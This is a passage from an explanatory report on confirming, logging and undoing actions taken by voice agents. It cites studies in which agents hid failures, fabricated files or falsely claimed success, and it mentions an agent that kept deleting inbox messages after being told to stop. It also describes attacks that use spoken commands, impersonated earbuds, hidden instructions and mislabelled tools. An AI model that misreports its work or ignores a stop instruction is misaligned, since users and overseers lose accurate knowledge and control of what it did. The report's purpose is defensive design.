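An agent should act only on a clear "yes", even though it will sometimes have to ask again. When RoomLine had the right detail, callers said "yes" 94% of the time, but the recogniser detected a "yes" only 87% of the time, so about one correct request in eight would have needed a second question. Recognisers have improved since then, but noise still causes errors, and some models can transcribe silence as "okay".

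### Reading back the details

RoomLine's questions stated the detail being confirmed, as in "Did you say 10 a.m.?". When the detail was wrong, callers tried to correct the system in 250 of 279 cases (90%).

RoomLine also used implicit confirmation, in which it mentioned a detail while asking about something else. For instance, it might mention a 2 p.m. start while asking when the booking should end. When the detail was wrong, callers corrected it immediately in only 111 of 229 cases (48%). They came back to another 49 errors later in the conversation, which would be too late if an agent had already sent an email.

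These two rates aren't directly comparable because RoomLine usually chose the type of question based on its confidence. Callers also ignored many errors that didn't affect their booking, such as an unrequested whiteboard. But *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs* also found that people who discovered an error through an implicit confirmation were less likely to recover and took longer to do so. Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts offer a likely reason in *Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, citing evidence that people become unsure how to respond when a system presents wrong information as correct.

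A good confirmation question would be "Send Anna Weber fifty pounds for dinner?", because it states the recipient, the amount and the purpose. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, treats reading back dates, amounts, codes and spelled-out names as standard practice. It accepts a read-back even when the transcript seems to match, because a speech recogniser can write the same text for words that sounded different.

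Reading details back works less well when they sound alike. "Anna" and "Hannah" are about as easy to confuse in the agent's question as in the user's request, so the agent should add a surname or the last digits of a phone number. It can also say "five zero pounds" to distinguish fifty from fifteen.

The main drawback of spoken confirmation is the time it takes. At 150 words a minute, a 12-word question takes about five seconds and a 100-word email takes 40. For a long email, the agent could give the recipient and subject and offer to read the rest, but a user who declined wouldn't notice a changed sentence in the middle.

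Confirming several details or actions at once saves time. In its design guide *Requesting confirmation*, the speech company Nuance warns that unnecessary confirmations can double the length of an interaction and recommends grouping related items. *PrefIx* (2026) describes a preference for confirming a group of related actions once before they run. An agent could ask "Cancel your meetings with Anna, Tom and Mark?" instead of asking three questions, but the user then has to remember all three names.

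### Asking for a detail again

The agent can ask "How much should I send?" instead of a yes-or-no question, and act only if the answer matches the original request. This prevents a habitual "yes", or an attacker's recording of one, from confirming the action.

To avoid recognition errors, Ray and colleagues instructed the customer-service agents in their tests to have callers spell names, email addresses and customer numbers letter by letter. People also repeat details without being told to. When RoomLine asked callers to confirm a wrong detail, 27% of their replies were neither "yes" nor "no", and about 70% of those gave the correct value. An agent should accept that value as a correction and not keep asking for a "yes" or "no".

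Neither study tested whether repeating a detail helps people catch an agent's mistakes, so the effect of repetition on d is unknown. Repetition also adds recognition errors. If the recogniser gets an amount right 95% of the time, it will get it right both times about 90% of the time (0.95²), and about one correct payment in ten will need another attempt. Repetition also doesn't stop an attacker who chose the amount, since they can repeat it too. The method may be worthwhile for an unusually large payment, but few people would tolerate it for everyday messages.

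### A delay with a chance to cancel

An agent can also treat silence as approval. For example, it says "Texting Anna that you're late", waits five seconds, and sends the message unless the user says "stop".

The model in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* may tell the user that work is starting before it makes a tool call, and it must not claim success before the task is complete. The announcement gives the user a reason to object, but the software must also delay the action long enough for the user to stop it.

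Silence is weak evidence of consent, because the user may not have heard the announcement or may be talking to someone else. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined users' responses to 395 proposals from AI assistants in typed chats. Users explicitly accepted 7% and implicitly accepted 41% by moving the proposed activity forward. They neither acknowledged nor built on another 24%, so not objecting didn't show that they agreed.

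RoomLine's implicit confirmations give a rough idea of d for this design, because callers had to object without being asked a direct question. If the user catches 48% of errors this way and the delay costs 2p, the average net benefit for the £5 message in the earlier table is 10p, compared with 12.5p for a direct question. For the £100 payment, it is £2.38, compared with £4.40. The difference is small for the message, but large enough for the payment to justify a direct question.

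If the phone loses its connection during the five-second delay, the user's "stop" can't reach the server, so the server shouldn't send the message just because the time is up. It would be safer for the server to wait until the phone reports that the five seconds passed without an objection, although a poor connection would then delay some messages.

### A tap, gesture or face scan

A second channel is a way to approve a request other than the channel that carried it, such as a tap on a watch. An attacker who plays voice commands through a loudspeaker can't tap the watch. Stealing an access token or using a computer to impersonate the earbuds won't get the request approved either, as long as the server requires separate proof that the approval came from the watch.

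Requiring a tap on the earbud would stop an attack from a loudspeaker, but the tap reaches the phone through the same Bluetooth connection as the sound. A device that poses as the earbuds could fake the tap, or a nod that the earbuds' sensors would normally detect. A face scan on the phone avoids that problem and adds evidence of who is approving the action.

The second device, such as a phone or watch, should also show or announce the details of the action. It can take the recipient and amount directly from the pending tool call. If it displays only "Approve?", the user still depends on what they heard through the earbuds, which an attacker may have altered.

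None of the studies in this section measured a second channel with a voice agent, so the case for one rests on how these attacks work. A second channel won't stop users from approving actions by habit, as the survey of software developers shows, but it may make the agent less tiring to use. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of conversational agents with graphical interfaces, found that voice interaction increased users' sense of burden, partly because the system also gave its feedback by voice. A vibration on the wrist could replace some of that speech, though the user would need a free hand to respond.

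The table compares the five designs. The costs are estimates.

| Design | Cost to the user | Share of errors caught | If an attacker can say "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare yes or no | One or two seconds | Unknown, but the user hears no details | Little protection |
| Reading back details | About five seconds | 90% in RoomLine | The user must hear the question and object in time |
| Repeating a detail | Five to ten seconds | Unknown | Stops an attacker who doesn't know the detail |
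| Delay with a cancel option | A short wait | 48% for RoomLine's closest equivalent | No "yes" needed, so the user must hear the announcement and cancel |
| Tap on a watch or face scan | A free hand or a look at the phone | Unknown | Stops attackers who control only the sound |

### How Apple decides when to ask

Just before an action runs, Apple's system assesses its risk from a description of its side effects and the current state of the system. Actions that use one of Apple's templates receive this description automatically. Deleting data, sending it elsewhere and changing shared content can all count as risky. If the system rates the risk as high, it asks the user to confirm, and the action doesn't run if the user declines.

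In the formula, the side effects roughly correspond to L and the system's state helps to estimate p, so even a timer may sometimes need a confirmation question. Apple's talk doesn't mention adjusting for d, so someone who approves everything may get the same questions as someone who listens carefully. It also gives no threshold and no figures on how often the system asks.

Developers who build their own agents with Apple's Foundation Models framework can add a check that runs before every tool call. In Apple's example, an app requests confirmation before ordering tea, and if the user refuses, an error stops the order. The developer writes the confirmation question, so it could be just "Continue?", with no mention of the tea or the price.

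Ordinary software enforces this check, so the model can't skip it even if a hidden instruction tells it to. Telling an agent to ask first is a much weaker safeguard. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, from May 2026, found that screening actions by risk was the only approach claimed to combine high security with asking users few questions, and that no product used it. Apple presented a very similar system a month later. Tests with real users are needed to determine whether it achieves both.

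### Plaud's simpler rule

Plaud told TechRadar that its agent asks for permission before anything changes or leaves the user's Plaud environment. That includes editing or deleting files, sending an email and fetching outside data. The agent can read and search the user's own notes without asking, because Plaud thinks requiring permission for this would make the agent much less useful.

The rule is easy for users to predict, and it covers web requests, which can leak private data. But it treats correcting a typo in a note much like sending an email to a client. Confirming both means more prompts, and people may start approving them without listening.

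Plaud calls the user's notes a closed, trusted environment, but they include transcripts of other people's speech, which could contain instructions for the agent. The agent would still need permission to act outside that environment, so the user has a chance to stop an attack. Whether they notice a problem depends on which details the agent includes when it asks for permission. For example, Pero's earbuds set a deadline two weeks away instead of one. A question about adding the task could have revealed the mistake only if it included the date.

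Plaud and Yuma Voice AI both describe their own products without giving test results. Yuma, a customer-service company, says its agents get a spoken confirmation before actions such as refunds and address changes. *Voice Agents* points out that Yuma's account is not an independent evaluation of whether the agents act only with proper authorisation.

### How to keep an agent hands-free

Constant confirmation questions take away much of the benefit of hands-free use. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Someone who makes 30 requests a day would spend only four minutes on eight-second confirmations, but each one would interrupt them while they talk, cook or drive.

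One answer is to let users set limits in advance. Yan asked some participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. These rules reduced the average number of questions from 18 to 11. However, the time participants spent, including choosing the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, which could be due to chance.

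The rules also gave less protection than asking about everything. Participants with rules blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond their task, compared with 60% among participants who decided on every action. Those with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action beyond their task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group.

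Advance limits may still work. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered, without any question to the user. The categories were also very broad, and someone who hesitates to allow all spending might accept "up to £10 a day to people I've paid before". Yan didn't test limits like that. The daily total matters because an attacker could otherwise make many small payments.

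Limits also need to be easy to change. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It found that most of the commercial agents prominently offered continuous control, but few of the other systems let users edit or revoke permissions. An owner who discovers a suspicious payment should be able to withdraw permission immediately by voice, while raising a limit should require an unlocked phone.

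Software can also try to predict which permissions the user would grant. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that this could substantially reduce the number of questions. It also found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake, so the predictions need to change with the user's experience. One risk is that the software will learn from approvals the user gave out of habit. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

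Another approach is to skip confirmation for reversible actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always asking before irreversible actions, such as sending an email, and generally not asking before reversible ones. It counts web searches as reversible, but if a search leaks private data, the user can't take that data back.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) avoids part of this problem by classifying actions by the damage they could do as well as by whether the agent can undo them. Software blocks forbidden actions, runs low-risk ones and asks the user about the rest. If it misclassifies an action, it can block something useful or let something dangerous through.

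A developer can also limit the number of questions directly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies interruption budgets, which cap an agent's questions so that it saves them for the most valuable ones. A budget works well for questions such as which of two cafés the user meant, but less well for payments, because an attacker might use it up by triggering trivial questions first.

For high-risk actions, the agent can prepare everything and wait for the user to approve it on their phone. It might say "The transfer to Anna is ready on your phone", and the user can approve it later with a face scan. This protects the user from an attacker who controls only the audio, but it doesn't help someone who needs to pay for a taxi immediately. If several actions are waiting, the user may also approve them all without checking.

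A developer's post on Apple's forum, *Pre-Effectuation Execution Finality for Siri and App Intents*, proposes building a similar step into the operating system. Payments, messages and other serious actions would run only if they passed a separate check before it expired. The proposal is not an Apple plan.

### People who cannot use a screen

Requiring a screen for high-risk actions could exclude people who rely on voice because they can't see or handle a phone. Many blind people use phones with a screen reader, which reads the display aloud, so they can approve actions on a phone if the app labels its buttons properly and allows enough time.

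*Are We There Yet?* (2026) studied how blind people use agents that operate a computer. The researchers built their own prototype because many existing systems assumed that the user could see, which made them difficult to test with blind participants. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that an agent's actions often change a web page before the user can inspect the result. An agent should therefore describe an important change before making it.

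*Morae* (2025) presents an agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when the user has to make a choice. It plays one sound when it is waiting for an answer and a different one when it has completed an action. Sighted earbud users would benefit too, because they could tell a question from a report before the agent spoke.

Other people have difficulty giving the answer. *Confirmation detection in human-agent interaction using non-lexical speech cues* (2017) describes a study in which 52 people, including 18 older adults and 18 people with cognitive impairments, planned their week with a virtual assistant. The researchers didn't tell them to use particular phrases. People may naturally say "mhm" to agree, but speech recognisers typically miss it. An agent could learn to accept "mhm" for a reminder and still require a clear "yes" for a payment. Users who need more time to speak should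 also be able to extend the time they have to cancel an action.

Someone who can't tap a watch might be able to use a large button or a switch attached to a wheelchair, as long as it connects to the phone separately from the earbuds. For people who can use only their voice, the agent could read back the details, ask the user to repeat one, and check through the earbuds that the wearer is the one speaking. These checks offer less protection than a second channel because an attacker who impersonates the earbuds could defeat all three. A low daily spending limit would keep any loss small while still letting these users use the agent.

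## Finding out afterwards what the agent did

A user who approved an action still needs to know whether it happened, and a user whose agent acts without asking can learn what it did only from its report. Through earbuds, that report is usually a spoken sentence or two, generated by the same model that chose the actions.

### What a short spoken reply leaves out

Vinkenroye's server prompts the model to keep replies to two or three sentences, without bullet points, code or web addresses, because formatting sounds bad when a synthetic voice reads it. This makes the replies easier to listen to, but it rules out a list of steps or a link to the result.

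Suppose the user says, "Move tomorrow's budget meeting to Thursday at three, and email the new slides to Anna and Tom." The agent might make six tool calls:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Find tomorrow's budget meeting | Found at 2 p.m. |
| Check Thursday at 3 p.m. | Free |
| Move the meeting | Moved |
| Find the newest slides | Found |
| Attach the slides to a reply in last week's budget thread | Failed because the file was too large |
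| Send the reply | Sent to Anna, Tom and Mark, who was also in the thread |

The agent then says, "The meeting's now on Thursday at three, and I've emailed Anna and Tom." All of that is true, but the user will wrongly assume that Anna and Tom have the slides and that nobody else got the email. The agent could have mentioned both problems within the three-sentence limit. The limit did make the model choose what to mention, though, and the prompt doesn't tell it to put failures first. Adding that instruction would make the reply a few seconds longer, and only when something had gone wrong.

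The user also can't go back over what they heard. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper about a small display for voice conversations, describes speech as linear and transient. It also cites evidence that people remember their own words better than words they were given, so the user may remember asking for the slides more clearly than the agent's vague answer. *VoCa* (2026) describes an assistant that draws on a screen while it talks. Anything it spoke without drawing "was gone once said". The drawing also sometimes contradicted the speech, so a display doesn't guarantee an accurate report.

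Vinkenroye's server can lose the agent's report completely. As published, the script saves neither the dictated text nor the reply, and it deletes the sound file before it responds to the phone. The agent may keep its own history, but the script doesn't check whether it does. The script generates the speech after the agent has finished, so if the speech software fails, the phone gets an error message even though the agent has already done the job. If the agent returns no text, the server replies "No response", whether or not the agent acted. Someone who hears that may repeat the request, and the agent may do the job twice. A line or two of code could save each request and reply to a file.

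### Claims of success after failure

An agent can mislead its user by leaving out a problem or by claiming work it didn't do. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks made partly or wholly impossible, for example by disabling the tool for reading a file. With that tool disabled, agents gave an answer without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When asked to download a file without a download tool, agents concealed the failure in 72% of cases and made up a file in 22%.

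Strict answer formats, such as multiple choice, made agents more likely to hide a failure. When Guo and colleagues dropped the format requirement for three models that often hid failures, the share of failures they hid fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. The study didn't test whether a looser requirement, such as a limit of two or three sentences, has a similar effect. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but the three models still hid 25–50% of failures.

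Agents make false claims on ordinary tasks too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 typed customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures (36%, or about 6% of all conversations) the agent claimed success in its last message. GPT-5.2 claimed success after 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking after 79%, so a model that reasons at length isn't necessarily more truthful.

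Agents claimed success in nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks but only 3% of the failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the result. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone can check them, although Advani warns that one kind of task is too little evidence for this. An earbud user, like the airline customer, can't see the booking.

A second language model is a poor check on the agent's report. The models Advani tried as judges tended to treat confident closing words as evidence of success. A person inspecting 10% of the conversations, selected by the best judge, would have found 13% of the false successes, compared with 72% if a simple classifier trained on word patterns had selected them. Half of the classifier's alerts were false, though, so checking the database directly would be better than using either.

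Newer models still do this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files. The tools worked and the files fitted within each model's input limit, but agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, they claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap.

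Among the incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents falsely claimed full coverage, they missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% when they had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues chose long, demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to short requests. But people do ask voice agents to review things such as email, and someone who hears "Nothing urgent in your email" can't tell from that whether the agent has read five messages or fifty.

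*CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots. An agent based on Astra wrongly claimed success in three of its 20 failed attempts (15%), and two based on Claude Opus did so in 27% and 34% of theirs. The Astra figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few failures.

Some false reports start from a step that succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated what the work had achieved. In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. A voice agent would make the same mistake if it told the user "Anna has it" when a mail server had only accepted the message for delivery.

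*AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, includes examples from everyday apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries during a Gmail clean-up and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In a Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested items, abandoned the removals and reported only the additions.

An agent that gives a false report can also create false evidence for it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that didn't check the page before announcing that it had booked flights, then added both flights to a real Google Calendar as "confirmed". A user who doubted the spoken report and checked the calendar would have found an entry that seemed to confirm it.

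### Evidence from voice calls

Those results all come from text-based agents. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in speech. Simulated callers made 3,300 calls to 11 voice systems that acted as a bank's card service, and a language model compared what each system said with the tool calls it made. A review of the 1,290 failed checks found at least 27 clear mismatches across 10 of the 11 systems. In 14 of these mismatches, no tool result supported the system's claim. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, when it had only ordered the new one.

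That is less than one mismatch per 100 calls, but it's a minimum, because the reviewers counted only mismatches that the judge's explanation explicitly described.

A listener can easily accept a bad result. A later test, *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), gave 14 voice systems harder calls about energy bills, with two to four requests in each. Of the 2,072 calls in which the simulated caller considered its goal met, 1,122 (54.2%) had failed. The caller heard assurances such as "your payment is recorded" but couldn't see whether the agent had recorded the right amount.

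A call counted as failed even if the agent did the right thing but skipped a required step, such as quoting the terms before setting up a payment plan, so the 54.2% isn't a rate of false claims. A Gemini voice model played the caller, and real customers may be more suspicious. The company Veris AI produced both studies using its own simulation platform. Neither study gave the same agent the same tasks in speech and in text, so it remains unknown whether agents make more false claims when they speak.

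### What a useful record contains

The record of what an agent did should come from other software, because the agent's own account is unreliable. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that when an attack or a bug affects an agent, the code that misbehaves also writes the record.

| What to keep | Where it should come from | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The audio, or the transcript the agent received | The phone or server | A misheard name or a second voice |
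| What started the request | The phone or server | A false activation or a stolen token |
| The outside text the agent read | The software that runs the tools | A hidden instruction in an invitation |
| Each tool call as executed | The software that runs the tools | An extra recipient |
| The result | The service that received the call | A failed attachment or a declined payment |
| The time of each step | Each of these systems | A duplicate, or an action while the user was asleep |

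*Voice Agents* distinguishes between producing a tool call, sending it and finding out what happened. A log that marks all three as "done" is misleading. After a timeout, for instance, the accurate entry is "sent, result unknown". The log should also include requests that the agent refused or ignored. Negi and colleagues note that the correct outcome may be no action, and someone can verify that only with a trace showing that nothing changed.

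*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a practical way to build part of this record. The software that runs the tools creates a signed receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and a hash of the input and output. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The software also extracts facts such as names, prices and dates, and compares them with the agent's reply. It can catch claims about calls that never took place and calls that the agent fails to mention.

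In the budget example, the last receipt would list three recipients, but the agent named only two. The failed attachment would also have a receipt, but the agent didn't mention it. Reporting all six calls would be tedious, so the software needs a rule for what the agent must include. It could require the agent to report failures, unexpected recipients and anything involving money. The user would then hear, "The slides were too large to attach, and Mark got the email too." This adds about four seconds, and the user can ignore the routine steps.

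These receipts are only as trustworthy as the computer that creates them. If an OpenClaw agent has full access to its owner's machine, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to change the log or the signing key. In *Notarized Agents*, each service that the agent contacts signs a receipt with its own key instead, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The agent can't fake or change these receipts, because it doesn't control the keys.

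Every service has to issue signed receipts for this to work, and no outside service can confirm actions that stay on the owner's computer. A signed receipt also doesn't establish who made the request. If a thief uses a stolen token to send an email, the mail service will still issue a genuine receipt, so the record also needs to include the device or token that started the request.

Users also need to understand the record. In interviews for *Morae*, screen reader users said that an agent's visual action history seldom conveyed accurately whether a step had succeeded. A spoken history should start with problems and let the listener ask for more. If the user asks, "What did you do this morning?", ordinary software rather than the model should take the answer from the receipts, because the model could repeat an earlier mistake.

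### The privacy cost of a good record

A complete record would contain much of what an attacker or a curious relative would want to read. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which proposes records for auditing agents, warns that receipts can retain sensitive content and details that link entries to a person. It recommends controlling access, collecting less data and limiting how long the data is kept.

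The audio is the most sensitive part of the log. It can contain the voices of people who never agreed to be recorded, and a thief could use it to clone the owner's voice. The audio is also the best evidence of what went wrong, because a transcript can't show whether the recogniser misheard the user or the command came from a loudspeaker.

A phone has enough space to store recordings of spoken requests. Thirty ten-second requests a day make five minutes of audio, or about 0.9 MB at 24 kilobits a second. Recording continuously for eight hours would take about 86 MB, which is still very little for a phone, but it would capture everyone the wearer spoke to.

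A reasonable compromise is to keep audio only for requests that led to an action, store it encrypted on the phone and delete it after a few days. This gives the user time to investigate a strange message, but the audio will be gone if they discover a fraudulent payment a month later. Transcripts could be kept longer, and a short list of actions, recipients, amounts and results could be kept longest. For long documents, the log can store a hash instead of the text. The user can then check whether a copy matches what the agent sent, but can't recover the document from the log.

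The agent should not be able to edit the log. It should also not be able to treat the log's contents as instructions, because a malicious invitation kept there as evidence could then influence the agent a second time.

### What the user can undo

A record lets the user find a mistake, but repairing it depends on what the action changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by their effect on the outside world. Looking up an appointment changes nothing, so there is nothing to reverse. If the agent moves the appointment, the software can move it back as long as it has saved the old time.

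For jobs with several steps, developers can use the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. In this pattern, each step has a compensating action that counteracts it. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the pattern to agents and requires explicit permission for actions that have no compensating action. It also notes that several agents may have to coordinate. For example, if one agent moves a meeting and another books the free slot, moving the meeting back causes a new conflict.

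An agent can compensate for some actions without reversing them. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. The recipient has still read the first message. The paper counts deleted account archives and completed payments as irreversible, and it says an interface must not present them as reversible. Its prototype shows which steps an undo would restore and marks those it can't repair. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) addresses disclosure explicitly for a similar reason, since deleting a shared document doesn't make people forget it.

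| Action | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Move a meeting | Restore the old time | Guests may have seen the change |
| Delete a file | Restore it from the bin or a backup | Nothing, if a copy still exists |
| Send an email | Send a correction | The recipient may have read it |
| Pay someone | Ask for a refund | The recipient may refuse |
| Share a location | Stop sharing | The recipient knows where the user was |

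In the budget example, "undo that" could restore the meeting but couldn't recall the email. The agent could offer to send Mark an explanation, but the user would have to approve that message too. Before undoing anything, the agent should say which parts it can reverse, so that the user doesn't take "okay" to mean that everything is back as it was.

Delayed sending lets the user undo some actions that would otherwise be irreversible. The software holds an email in an outbox for, say, two minutes, and the user can delete it before it goes out. Unlike a five-second pause for approval, this gives the user time to hear the agent's report and think about it. The agent must say "I'll send this in two minutes", since "I've sent it" would be false and would discourage the user from cancelling.

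A two-minute delay hardly matters for an email with slides, but it makes a text like "I'm outside" useless. The software could send short texts to frequent contacts immediately and hold messages that have attachments or new recipients. The software, rather than the agent, should also announce the held message, because an agent under an attacker's influence might not mention it. As with the five-second pause, the server should wait if the phone is offline.

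Developers also need to know which actions are safe to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. According to *Can You Undo It?*, the protocol's specification warns that software shouldn't rely on these labels unless they come from a trusted source. Otherwise, the maker of a malicious tool could label it as read-only to avoid both confirmation and logging.

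Few published designs include a way to undo what an agent did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. Some of these only correct the agent's own memory, so methods for undoing outside effects such as payments are even rarer.

Undo also works only if the user discovers the mistake in time. *Morae* reports a suggestion to announce a change and offer to undo it in the same message, such as "Page numbers added—accept or undo?". Asking after every small action would soon become tiring, but this kind of prompt suits changes that the software can fully reverse, because a user who doesn't answer loses little.

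### What Apple's systems show

iOS 27 has a separate Siri app in which users can read older conversations, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*. This helps someone who missed a spoken reply. But a conversation contains what the user and Siri said, so a false claim of success would appear there too.

Users can also export a report of the requests that their iPhone sent to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple uses when a task is too complex for the phone. The report doesn't show what Siri did in response, and it leaves out everything Siri handled on the phone. A user who wants to know whether Siri sent an email still has to look in the Mail app.

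iOS 27.2, released in October 2026, lets people keep Siri AI out of particular apps. BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access* explains that users add apps to an Excluded Apps list in the Siri settings. Excluding an app may also stop Siri from drafting emails or WhatsApp messages there, and can remove the app from search and suggestions. If the app is open, though, Siri may still be able to answer questions about what is on the screen. The list limits what can go wrong later, but it says nothing about what Siri has already done.

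Apple is giving Mac users more control over other companies' agents. On 16 November, it announced changes in the second test version of macOS 27.3, whose finished version was due in December. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that users will be able to let an automation tool work with Mail but not Messages, and to make an app ask each time it needs access. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is using the new permission to control another. Apple also encourages users to grant access to particular folders instead of the whole disk.

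These limits could reduce the damage from a home-made agent such as OpenClaw, but they don't apply to permissions that users have already granted. An owner who gave an agent access to the whole disk has to change the setting. According to ifun.de's *macOS 27.3*, users can also turn off the new warnings with typed commands, which removes some of the added controls.

Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reported that some early testers disliked the indicator because they couldn't dismiss it. One complained that it appeared even for window-management apps they had already approved. If it's visible most of the day, people will probably stop noticing it. It also shows that an app is in control but doesn't list what the app does. Someone speaking through earbuds to a Mac at home won't see it.

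Mynavi News reported that Apple's developer preview of 3 November introduced "skills", which combine several app actions into one task for Siri AI. A single spoken request could then produce a chain like the six calls in the budget example, across apps from different companies, which makes a proper record more important.

A developer had asked Apple about this in June 2026, in the forum thread *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*. The developer's questions included whether Apple supported an audit trail, so that an app could show users what Siri AI had done for them and when, and what happens when a multi-step task fails partway through. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested asking in the main forums. It is unclear whether Apple has answered there since. The changes Mynavi News and Help Net Security describe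 in November include permissions and an indicator, but no history of actions.
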